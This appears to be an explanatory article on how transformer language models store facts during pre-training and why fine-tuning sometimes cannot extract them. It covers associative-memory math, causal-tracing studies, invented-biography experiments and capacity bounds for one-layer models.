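# How transformers learn facts in pre-training and what fine-tuning can then use

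## Facts, weights and the two stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and developers train them in two stages. Pre-training, which takes far longer, adjusts the network's numerical weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning briefly continues the training on a small, chosen dataset, often questions paired with answers, so that the model learns a particular format or task.

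Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pre-training. Suppose the training text mentions several times that Ada, who is invented like the other people in this section, comes from Paris. After enough repetitions, the model completes "Ada was born in" with "Paris". Its developers then fine-tune it on questions about other people's birthplaces. When a user asks where Ada was born, the model answers "Tokyo", even though nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the fact about her. A confident wrong answer of this kind is usually called a hallucination. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) starts from the observation that a model can learn a fact in pre-training and still fail to give it after fine-tuning.

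A fact triple consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Ada, birthplace, Paris), written (s, r, a). A template is one wording of a relation, so "was born in" and "is a native of" are two templates for birthplace. The weights store a fact if they determine its answer under some prompt or probe. Extraction, which is harder, means that the model correctly answers a question about a stored fact when the fine-tuning data did not contain that question. The model in the example has stored Ada's birthplace but fails to extract it. Whether fine-tuning can use a fact depends a good deal on the form the fact takes in the weights, so we begin with the weights.

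### One prompt through one layer

For simplicity, we can treat the prompt "Ada was born in" as two tokens, "Ada" and "was born in". The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. It has to predict the next token from the last position, but the vector there doesn't yet contain any information about Ada.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The last position, with vector $x_T$, gives every position $i$ up to and including itself a score $x_i^\top Z x_T$, where $Z$ is the key-query matrix (in practice the product of two matrices, one for keys and one for queries). An operation called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

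$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\text{score}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\text{score}_j}}$$

If "Ada" scores 2 and "was born in" scores 0, the attention weights come to 0.88 and 0.12. The layer multiplies each token's vector by the value matrix $V$, adds up the results in those shares, and adds the total to what was already there:

$$h = x_T + \sum_i \alpha_i V x_i$$

The value matrix determines what an attended token contributes. It might pass on Ada's identity mostly unchanged for a later step to use, or it might turn Ada's vector directly into one that points towards Paris. In the second case, the value matrix itself stores the fact.

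Next comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), which acts on each position separately. It has two matrices. Writing $k_i$ for the rows of the first and $v_i$ for the columns of the second, its output is

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each $k_i$ measures how far the input matches some direction, and a match adds the corresponding $v_i$ to the output. The layer adds this to $h$, takes the dot product of the result with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary, and applies softmax again to get probabilities.

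Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the token was "Paris", the loss is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning normally uses the same loss and update rule on different data.

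### An associative memory worked by hand

The simplest thing that can hold a fact is a single matrix. Choose a vector for each subject and one for each answer, and form

$$W = \sum (\text{answer vector})(\text{subject vector})^\top$$

Each term is an outer product, a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of the answer vector times the $j$-th number of the subject vector. Multiplying $W$ by a subject vector gives the sum of all the stored answer vectors, each scaled by the dot product between its own subject vector and the input. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson both described linear associative memories of this kind in 1972.

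Two facts fit comfortably in two dimensions. Let Ada be (1, 0) and Ben (0, 1) among the subjects, and let Paris be (0, 1) and Tokyo (1, 0) among the answers. (Subjects and answers live in separate spaces, so it does no harm that the same numbers turn up in both.) Ada comes from Paris and Ben from Tokyo. The first outer product has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), the second has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and their sum is

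$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W$ by Ada's vector gives (0, 1), which is exactly the vector for Paris. Multiplying it by Ben's gives (1, 0), the vector for Tokyo. Recall is perfect because the two subject vectors are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), so neither fact interferes with the other.

If Ben's vector is instead (0.6, 0.8), it still has length one but overlaps with Ada's, with a dot product of 0.6. Building $W$ the same way gives the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and multiplying $W$ by Ada's vector gives (0.6, 1), which is Paris plus 0.6 of Tokyo. Paris still scores higher than Tokyo, but by a smaller margin. Softmax would give Paris a probability of 0.60, compared with 0.73 when the vectors were orthogonal.

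Adding a third person causes an error. Cleo, at (0.6, −0.8), also comes from Tokyo. Her term changes the rows of $W$ to (1.2, 0) and (1, 0), so Ada's vector now returns (1.2, 1), which is 1.2 for Tokyo and 1 for Paris. The memory gives the wrong city for Ada even though her fact is still in the sum. This happens because two overlaps of 0.6, each too small to cause an error alone, both add to Tokyo's score.

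No other $W$ would avoid this, because Ada's vector is the sum of Ben's and Cleo's, divided by 1.2. Any matrix that scores Tokyo highest for both Ben and Cleo must also score it highest for Ada. More dimensions would help, since random vectors in a large space are nearly orthogonal. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a matrix can then store far more facts than it has dimensions. Their theorem for the linear case assumes that no two subjects share an answer. This matters because a shared answer, like Ben and Cleo's, can force a wrong answer for a third subject.

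An MLP can avoid this problem without extra dimensions. Suppose it has three hidden units, where $k_1$ = (1, 0) has Paris as its $v_1$, and $k_2$ = (0, 1) and $k_3$ = (0, −1) both have Tokyo as their values. Ada activates only the first unit and gets Paris. Ben activates the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.8, and gets Tokyo. Cleo also gets Tokyo, with the third unit in place of the second. The ReLU lets the network handle Ben and Cleo separately, whereas a matrix's outputs for the two must add up to its output for their sum.

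Gradient descent produces outer products like these by itself. Nichani and colleagues note that one step from zero, on a loss that simply rewards agreement between output and answer, yields exactly the sum above. With cross-entropy, a step of size $\eta$ on a subject with vector $e$ and right answer $a$ adds

$$\eta\,\Big[(1-p_a)\,u_a - \sum_{y \neq a} p_y u_y\Big]\, e^\top$$

to $W$, where $u_y$ is the output vector of answer $y$ and $p_y$ its current probability. The step writes in the right answer and subtracts each wrong one in proportion to the probability it had. It does so along $e$, and any other subject whose vector overlaps with $e$ receives a share of the change. Fine-tuning on Ben can thus alter the answer about Ada.

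### Where trained models keep their facts

The search for such memories in real language models began with the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the MLP formula is almost the same as that of a known memory design, with the $k_i$ as keys and the $v_i$ as stored values. (These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention.) They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, ranging from passages ending in "substitutes" in the lowest layer to passages about television shows in the highest. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the word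 that followed its key's strongest passage in at most 3.5% of cases, and in the lower ten layers it almost never did. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but few of these key-value pairs look like an entry for a single fact.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) provided evidence about facts themselves in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using a method called causal tracing. They ran a factual prompt through GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and saved the internal vectors. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Then they repeated the noisy run while restoring one saved vector at a time. Restoring the MLP output in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by up to 6.6 points.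 Restoring the attention output at the same token raised it by 1.6 points, though attention had a larger effect at the end of the prompt.

To test the idea on the weights, Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix of one MLP as a linear associative memory and overwrote single facts in it. When the keys are orthogonal, their edit amounts to adding (new answer − old answer)(subject)$^\top$. The edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of the statements in a standard benchmark. But Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing layers other than the ones causal tracing singles out can also change a fact, so a successful edit does not prove that the fact had been in the edited matrix.

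That mismatch prompted Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how a model retrieves a fact from its weights during a prediction. In GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, early MLPs first enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many associated words, which for Joe Montana included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Information about the relation then reaches the last position, and attention in the upper layers reads the wanted attribute from the enriched vector. Switching off ten consecutive MLPs in the early layers of GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. Attention contributed more to the readout. Its output had the final answer as the top token in at least one layer for 68.2% of queries, against 31.3% for the MLPs. The attention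 heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) also did more than copy, since in 30% of GPT-2's readouts and 39% of GPT-J's, some head's own parameters mapped the subject to the answer.

Those three papers intervened on models after training, while later experiments control the training itself. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to memorise 262,144 random pairs, keeping one part or another of the model frozen at its random starting values.

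| Parts trained | Pairs recalled | Bits stored per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 2.98 |
| Everything except the key and query matrices | 69% | 2.25 |
| Everything except the MLPs | 19% | 1.13 |

Freezing the MLPs halves the number of trained parameters, so some loss was expected, but each remaining trained parameter also stored much less. The middle row is perhaps more surprising, because the key and query matrices make up only about 8% of the parameters, yet freezing them reduced the number of stored pairs by nearly a third. The paper's original title, *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, separates the two roles more sharply than these results support. Dong and colleagues conclude that the MLPs do most of the memorisation, with help from attention.

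A weight swap gives more direct evidence. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained one-layer models on random sequences of 100 bits, then trained them for equally long on a new set. The models forgot the first set. The researchers then combined the MLP weights from before the switch with the attention weights from the end of training. Without further training, this hybrid recalled the first set at above-chance accuracy, so the old MLP must have held at least some of the information specific to those sequences. Attention had learned something more reusable. From its output, a linear classifier could identify, with more than 80% accuracy, which of 1,000 unseen sequences the model was processing.

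Results from large pre-trained models are less consistent. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites that Meng and colleagues found, an early one in the MLPs and a late one in attention, in all four models traced. But in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models and found the early-MLP pattern in GPT and most LLaMA models but a different one in the Qwen family, where restoring early attention outputs had a large effect. Their tests of attention's role in Qwen gave mixed results. Severing the most affected attention layer in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the effect by only 8%, against 84% for the corresponding MLP layer, whereas blocking five consecutive early attention layers did serious damage. Early attention also combines the tokens of a multi-token name, and disrupting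 that step would look much the same. The results support a larger role for attention in Qwen models but do not establish that it has replaced the MLPs as the place where facts are stored.

The evidence is weaker for the idea that each fact is stored in one place. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers through which a subject's vector must pass before LLaMA 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can give the right answer. Most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent ones, and for more than 80% of facts a second, deeper set also worked. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers simplistic. Because their method swaps whole layers, it provides evidence against storage in specific layers but doesn't show how the work is divided between MLP and attention.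 They also do not know whether the model ever uses the second set of layers when nothing is swapped.

Mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller ones and send every token through a few of them, vary in the same way. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced about half of a layer's effect on factual answers in one Qwen3 model to a single expert. In Mixtral, they found no special effect from the expert they selected, only from the pair of experts that processed the token.

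### Why theorists work with one layer

To explain how the facts came to be where they are, and what later training will do to them, we have to follow the weights through training. Nobody can do this by hand for a full-sized model. Even a standard one-layer transformer has, by Xu and Chen's count, seven weight matrices and two normalisation steps, all of which influence one another. To simplify the model, they merge the key and query matrices into one, fix the second matrix of the MLP, replace normalisation with a constant and drop the information about word order, which leaves two matrices to train.

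Fixed, orthogonal embeddings simplify the mathematics further. In the hand-worked memory, a gradient step on Ben changes the scores for Ada only if their vectors overlap. When they don't, the scores for each subject follow their own equation, so training a large matrix splits into many small problems. Attention and the MLP connect some of these problems again, but they leave a manageable set of numbers to track: how much attention goes to the subject and to the relation, and how strongly each supports each answer. We can use these numbers to calculate which part of a triple the model learns first and how fine-tuning on some facts affects facts left out of the fine-tuning data.

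A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ orthogonal embeddings, and orthogonality rules out the kind of interference that lost Ada's birthplace. Nichani and colleagues use random embeddings for their capacity results, which brings the overlaps back. They still hold the embeddings fixed, arguing that embeddings serve a whole network and cannot adapt to one small task within it. This is a real restriction, because a model that can train its embeddings can store facts in them, as a later section describes. The simplification made little difference on a related task. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) reports that training every parameter of a two-layer model, including the embeddings, gave loss and memory measurements similar to those of its simplified version.

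Reducing the model to one layer changes more, because attention runs before the MLP in each layer. Anything the MLP adds at the subject's position then comes too late for attention to move it to the end of the prompt. GPT-2 and GPT-J have been found to enrich the subject's representation first and read out the answer afterwards, which takes at least two layers. If its embeddings are fixed, a one-layer model has to store facts either in the value matrix, like the GPT-2 heads that map subjects directly to answers, or in the MLP, which at the final position acts on the mix of subject and relation information that attention has moved there.

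## Invented biographies: facts that were memorised but could not be extracted

Extraction is hard to test on a model trained on web text. If the model correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have drawn on a biography of Lincoln, or its training data may have contained the exact question and answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ruled out the second possibility by inventing 100,000 people and training models from scratch on only their biographies.

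### One biography per person

Each invented person has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The first five are independent random draws from 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The work city is always the city of the employer's headquarters. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute and always in that order, with the wording of each drawn from about 50 templates. The full name appears only in the first sentence, and the others use pronouns.

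Allen-Zhu and Li pre-trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-type model on about 540 passes through the biographies. By then it could predict the first token of an attribute from the preceding text with over 99% accuracy. They fine-tuned it on six questions about each of 50,000 people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", then tested it on the same questions about the other 50,000. Pre-training had included the second group's biographies, so a correct answer about them counts as extraction.

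The model answered 9.7% of these questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%. Some of its other correct answers were probably guesses, since 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York and a model that always answers "New York" would get that share of work cities right.

When Allen-Zhu and Li let fine-tuning change all the weights, the model answered almost perfectly about the people in the fine-tuning data, so it had learned the question format. A larger model, with 682 million parameters and trained for 1,350 passes through the biographies, also failed on the half of the people left out of that data. Forgetting during fine-tuning explains little of the failure, since LoRA, which freezes the pre-trained weights and trains only a small correction to them, raised the score slightly at best.

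Changing the pre-training text did help. The number of training steps stayed the same, so when there were five versions of each biography, each appeared about a fifth as often as a single version would have.

| Biographies of each person in pre-training | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, standard order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
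| Five rewordings, standard order | 41% |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Repeating the full name in every sentence also helped, and adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%.

### What the model had tied each fact to

To find out what the extra versions had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the pre-trained model and trained linear classifiers to predict a person's attributes from its final-layer vectors. They placed these probes at six points in the biography, each just before an attribute. The first comes after a phrase like "Anya Briar Forger was born on", when the model has read the name but no attributes.

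In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer scored about 2% at the first point, which is close to guessing. It stayed near that level through the birth date, birth city, university and major, then jumped to almost 100% at the last token before the employer. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the same probe scored 99.9% at the first point, and the probes for the other attributes were about as accurate. Rewording alone gave 5.5% for the employer, and adding the full name to every sentence raised this to 98.1%.

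The words "was born on" might have contributed to the probe's accuracy at that first point, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a probe that received only the person's name. Across all versions of the pre-training data, its accuracy closely matched that of fine-tuned models on held-out people. Fine-tuning could extract a fact roughly to the extent that pre-training had linked it to the person's name.

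The training loss does not particularly favour using the name. When the model predicts Anya's employer, her name is several sentences back, and her birth date, birth city, university and major are all closer. Birth date and birth city together identify almost everyone in this dataset, because there are 13.4 million possible combinations for 100,000 people and fewer than 1% share theirs. A model can therefore predict almost every employer with rules like "born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, so works at Meta". The exact sequence of phrases in a single biography can identify the person just as well.

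Rewording makes the phrases unreliable, and shuffling makes the order of attributes unreliable too. When a shuffled version puts the employer first, the model can predict it only from the name. With five random orders, this happens at least once for about 60% of people. With one random order, it happens for only one person in six, and the birth date loses its fixed place next to the name. This probably explains why a single shuffle lowered the score.

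Allen-Zhu and Li checked this account by shuffling the sentences in pairs, so that the university always came before the major, for example. The probe for the second attribute in a pair then improved markedly once the model had read the first. They also trained a bidirectional model, which uses the text on both sides of a missing word and so depends less on order. It had trouble with most attributes, even with reworded biographies. If "Bellevue" is missing from "Bellevue, WA", the model can often guess it from "WA" without connecting the city with the person. The model did well on birth dates and majors, which are harder to guess from the neighbouring words.

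This also suggests why fine-tuning did not help. In terms of the earlier associative memory example, pre-training stored Anya's employer under a key made from her other attributes, but the question contains only her name. Fine-tuning can write a new link from a person's name to their employer only if the employer is in the fine-tuning data, which include Ben's employer but not Anya's. The model might still reach the fact by reciting Anya's biography from the beginning, but fine-tuning trains it to give the employer straight after the question.

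### Celebrities, and questions in pre-training

A developer may not need to rewrite every biography. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, and gave each of them five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original people kept one shuffled biography each. After fine-tuning on questions about celebrities only, the model correctly answered 86.8% of the questions about the original people, up from 4.4%. With more natural biographies, written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The probes could now find the original people's attributes at earlier tokens, often right after the name. The model seems to have learned a general way of storing biographies from those of the celebrities.

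The benefit depended on the two groups' biographies having similar formats. It was smaller when the original people's sentences had a fixed order and the celebrities' did not. Replacing the celebrities' biographies with text from Wikipedia and books improved the model's English, but it still extracted biographical facts poorly.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixed training, in which the model sees everyone's biographies and half the people's questions together from the start. It then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with a single biography per person. (Later papers quote 88.6% for this result.) The model first learned the answers to its training questions, then the biographies of the people they were about, then the other people's biographies, and finally how to answer questions about those other people. Answering a question requires recalling an attribute from a name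 alone, so the questions train the link between name and attribute that single biographies fail to produce. However, questions made up an extreme 80% of the training tokens, and accuracy fell when there were fewer of them.

The result also holds for models that already know a language. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ordinary pre-trained models on biographies of 10,000 invented people, with one fixed-order biography each. In a version for a Japanese language-processing conference in March 2026, they report that Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.7% of held-out questions after mixed training, but only 35.9% when it learned the biographies first and the questions afterwards. Pythia scored lower, but the gap was just as wide. Both trained versions of Llama could complete about 97% of the biography sentences, so they had stored nearly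 the same facts.

The two-stage model did worse on facts that appeared later in the biography. It got 78.9% of birth dates right, 47.8% of birth cities and 16.4% of employers, which were the fifth fact listed. It got 31.3% of blood types right even though they were listed last, but blood type has only eight possible values.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at the vectors near the top of the network, just before the layer whose output reveals the answer. They trained a linear readout on vectors from questions and applied it to vectors from biographies. In the two-stage model, the readout recovered many more answers from the biographies than from the questions. This gap could arise because a statement looks different from a question, or because the biography supplies all the earlier sentences. To test these explanations, they cut the biography down to the name and the relevant phrase, such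 as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". The gap shrank to less than 10 percentage points, so the earlier sentences had accounted for most of it.

Other probes gave similar results. For a person's job, the name and relation alone gave 81.6% of the accuracy achieved with the full biography in the mixed model, compared with 47.8% in the two-stage model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients. During mixed training, the gradients from the biography and from the question about a fact pushed the fact's internal vector in much the same direction, but in two-stage training the directions were less similar, even after the questions began.

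They also report that the biography and question vectors for a person's job were similar enough for recall to succeed for 76% of people in the mixed model, but only 20% in the two-stage model. I would put less weight on this result because the method compares the vectors in a subspace chosen partly to make failed recalls look different from successful ones, which produces some of the separation.

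### When one wording is enough

A model can sometimes still use a fact that it memorised in only one form. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise 100 invented facts for each of five relations, using strings like "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless token. They then fine-tuned it for one epoch on half of the facts, using a single real wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". The model answered 76% of questions about the other half correctly, up from 36% before fine-tuning. In another test with 100 facts about authors, eight epochs of fine-tuning on one fact were enough to reach about 75% accuracy on new wordings.

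This fits the account above, because only the subject and [X] come before the answer in these strings. Without a birth date or university to use as a substitute key, the model has to use the subject. It also needs [X], since it gave the right answer almost no probability from the subject alone. Fine-tuning then only has to connect [X] with a real wording, and that connection works for every fact of the relation. Varied text is useful when it prevents the model from relying on something a question won't contain.

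Wu and colleagues mostly test whether a model can answer direct questions, which is the easiest use of a fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), Qwen3-4B could recite a new fact after training on one repeated statement, but had trouble applying it or combining it with other facts. Training for 192 steps instead of 24 did not help. Replacing the repeated sentence with 24 different recall questions and restatements narrowed the accuracy gap to 5.4 percentage points.

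### How much invented people resemble real text

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) still uses invented biographies, with the same six attributes and the same reworded, shuffled format. The main advantage of these biographies is that the attributes are independent, so a model can't work out someone's birth city from their major and has to remember it.

Facts about real people are easier to predict from one another. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies into the web text used to train models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they chose names to suit each person's nationality. A model can sometimes guess one such fact from another without storing it. Related facts can also be harder to extract. In Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic data, the employer determined the work city, which was the hardest attribute to extract because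 the model tended to link it to the company instead of the person.

But the web describes well-known people in many wordings and orders, as the experiment did for its celebrities. I expect the failure to matter most for people and events that appear in only one or two documents.

The model may not store those rare facts in the first place. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies into ordinary web text. A 410-million-parameter model memorised almost none of them when they made up 30% of the training data, but about 80% when they made up 40%. At a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model had still memorised almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain that a small model's limited capacity goes to whatever reduces the loss most, and below a certain share, storing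 the biographies reduces it less than other uses of that capacity. The threshold is lower for larger models, but Gu and colleagues count less than 0.1% of the tokens in the pre-training data of one recent model family, OLMo 2, as coming from Wikipedia.

Much of what people want a model to learn is also more complicated than a birthplace. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, call the choice of wording trivial for biographical facts, and study 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that appeared after their models' training data had been collected. They compare paraphrases with what they call auxiliary views, meaning blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages that explain the same material in a different way. Every type of training used the same number of tokens about the documents. These are the multiple-choice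 results after 100 further steps of pre-training for OLMo-2 7B:

| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The gains are modest for stated facts and larger for conclusions. Any gain on stated facts is surprising, because the auxiliary views contain the exact words of the answers less often than the originals or paraphrases do. A model trained only on auxiliary views was worse at completing sentences based on the documents, so it had learned less of their wording. The 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the explanations, and the benefit grew with model size, up to 32 billion parameters.

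The explanations didn't have to come from a strong model. Lee and colleagues generated them in eleven ways, using models of different sizes and families, and all eleven worked better than paraphrasing. The model's size and its prior knowledge of the subject made no clear difference. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's advice that a small model can rewrite pre-training data even without prior knowledge of the facts.

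Paraphrases had almost no effect in this test, although they had been very effective for the invented biographies. Lee and colleagues attributed the difference to batch size, the amount of text used for each update of the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, while Hoyeon Chang and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that paraphrases made factual learning worse, used 2,048. When Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in batches of 64, its score on conclusions began to fall after about 20 repetitions of the original text, but with paraphrases it kept improving until about 40. At a batch size of 256, the scores with and without paraphrases were nearly equal, probably because a larger batch contains more unrelated text, which, like paraphrasing, protects against overfitting.

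The two experiments measure different things, so batch size can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues test a model directly after it has been trained on the documents, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li first fine-tune theirs on questions about other people. Paraphrases could make little difference to the first test and still determine whether a fact is tied to a person's name in a way that later fine-tuning can use.

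## A one-layer model that stores facts and first learns only the relation

The experiments with invented biographies show which facts a model can extract, but not how training produced each weight. Following the weights with equations requires a much smaller task. Nichani and colleagues use one with S subjects, such as countries, and R relations, such as capital and currency, where each pair of a subject and a relation has one answer. Each prompt has a subject and a relation at random positions, random noise tokens in the other positions, and an end marker, where the model has to predict the answer. To do this, the model has to find the subject and relation among the noise tokens and recall the answer for that pair.

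Each relation has up to D possible answers, and no two relations share an answer. Capitals and currencies meet this condition, but the birth cities and work cities in the biographies would not. Each relation is also a single token, so the setup doesn't cover relations that can be worded in different ways.

### Finding the answer with two lists

An attention layer can solve this task without an MLP. Suppose the value matrix turns "France" into the sum of the vectors for all of France's answers, and turns "capital" into the sum of the vectors for all capitals. Attention adds the two results:

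| Answer | From "France" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Euro | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cairo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Egyptian pound | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paris wins because it is the only answer on both lists.

This works only because the relations have separate answer sets. Suppose Ada was born in Paris and works in Tokyo, while Ben was born in Tokyo and works in Paris. Both cities are now on every list, and if the contributions of subject and relation simply add up, no set of weights can answer all four questions. To get both of Ada's answers right, "birth city" must raise Paris's score relative to Tokyo's more than "work city" does, but to get both of Ben's right, it must raise it less.

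An MLP can answer them because it acts on the subject and relation together. Attention only has to pass on the sum of the two tokens' vectors, and the MLP maps each of the S × R possible sums to its answer.

Nichani and colleagues prove that either method can reach 100% accuracy on their task. In both cases, attention needs enough capacity to separate the S + R useful tokens from the noise, which means that the number of heads times the dimension of each head must be at least about S + R. To store the facts in the MLP, its width m times the embedding dimension d must be at least about S × R, the number of facts. The width must also be at least about the number of facts that share the most common answer. ("About" hides factors that grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, here and in the other capacity results.)

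The attention-only method needs an embedding dimension of at least about R or D, whichever is larger. It stores S × R facts with about S × R parameters only if R is at least D. When there are few relations and many possible answers, as with birthplaces, it needs about S × D parameters, and the MLP needs far fewer.

They also trained such models on 32-token prompts with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. The number of facts a model could learn with 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total parameter count, for many ways of dividing the parameters between attention and the MLP. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, a model with fewer MLP parameters and more attention parameters could still score nearly 100%, as long as attention was large enough to filter out the noise.

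### Why overlapping embeddings hold more

The hand-worked memory lost Ada's birthplace because its subject vectors overlapped. Orthogonal embeddings prevent this, but they waste most of the matrix, which has d² entries and can then store only d facts.

Random embeddings of length one have dot products of around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. When we look up Ada's birthplace in the matrix, Ben's fact adds interference proportional to the product of two dot products, one between Ben and Ada and the other between Ben's city and a candidate city for Ada. This product is about $1/d$. The interference from different facts has random signs and partly cancels, so N facts produce a total of about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The right answer leads each competitor by 1 on average, and the interference is too small to erase this lead as long as N is well below $d^2$.

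Nichani and colleagues calculate that the lead has a variance of

$$\frac{2}{d} + \frac{1}{d^2} + \frac{2(N-2)}{d^2}$$

For 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.15, so a lead of 1 is almost seven standard deviations. The matrix would very probably recall every fact, ten times as many as it could with orthogonal embeddings. With 100,000 facts, the standard deviation rises to 0.45, and nearly every right answer would score lower than at least one of the 99,999 wrong ones.

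If many subjects share an answer, one of the two overlaps is no longer small, and the matrix's capacity can drop back to about d. Vivien Cabannes and colleagues found this lower capacity in earlier work on the same kind of memory.

An MLP removes the problem by shrinking the overlaps. With random weights in its first layer and a suitable activation function, it behaves like a matrix memory that uses a power of the dot product between two inputs instead of the dot product itself. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.03, and its cube is about 0.00003. The MLP can therefore store about m × d facts, even when they share answers. In a test with only 32 different answers, the number of facts that trained MLPs stored was proportional to m × d.

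### The fewest bits that could work

These capacities are close to the best possible. If each of N subjects is randomly assigned one of M answers, there are $M^N$ possible tables of facts. A model with B bits can take at most $2^B$ forms, so it needs at least $N \log_2 M$ bits to be able to store any of these tables.

Nichani and colleagues extend this argument to models too small to store every fact. Such a model does best by storing the most frequent facts, about $B/\log M$ of them, and guessing the rest. If the frequency of the x-th most common fact falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, with α greater than 1, the loss falls at best in proportion to $B^{1-\alpha}$ as the model grows. For α = 2, doubling the number of bits $B$ can at most halve the remaining loss. Cabannes and colleagues had considered the same scaling law.

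For the task with subjects and relations, a model that reaches zero loss needs at least

$$B \geq SR\log D + (1-c)\,RD\log\frac{|\mathcal V|}{D}$$

bits, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term counts the choice of one answer out of D for every fact. The other term is the cost of recording which tokens belong to each relation's answer set. It is small when there are many more subjects than answers, which the theorem assumes.

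A bound on bits doesn't by itself bound the number of parameters, because one very precise number can hold a lot of information. Other researchers have designed networks that memorise N labels with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, but each parameter needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits. Nichani and colleagues show that their matrix memory still works when each entry has only on the order of log d bits, so its capacity doesn't depend on unrealistic precision.

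### How much trained models store

The theorems give growth rates but no usable constant. Allen-Zhu and Li measured one in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. After 1,000 presentations of each fact, GPT-2-type models stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their depth, their width or the kind of biography. After only 100 presentations, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

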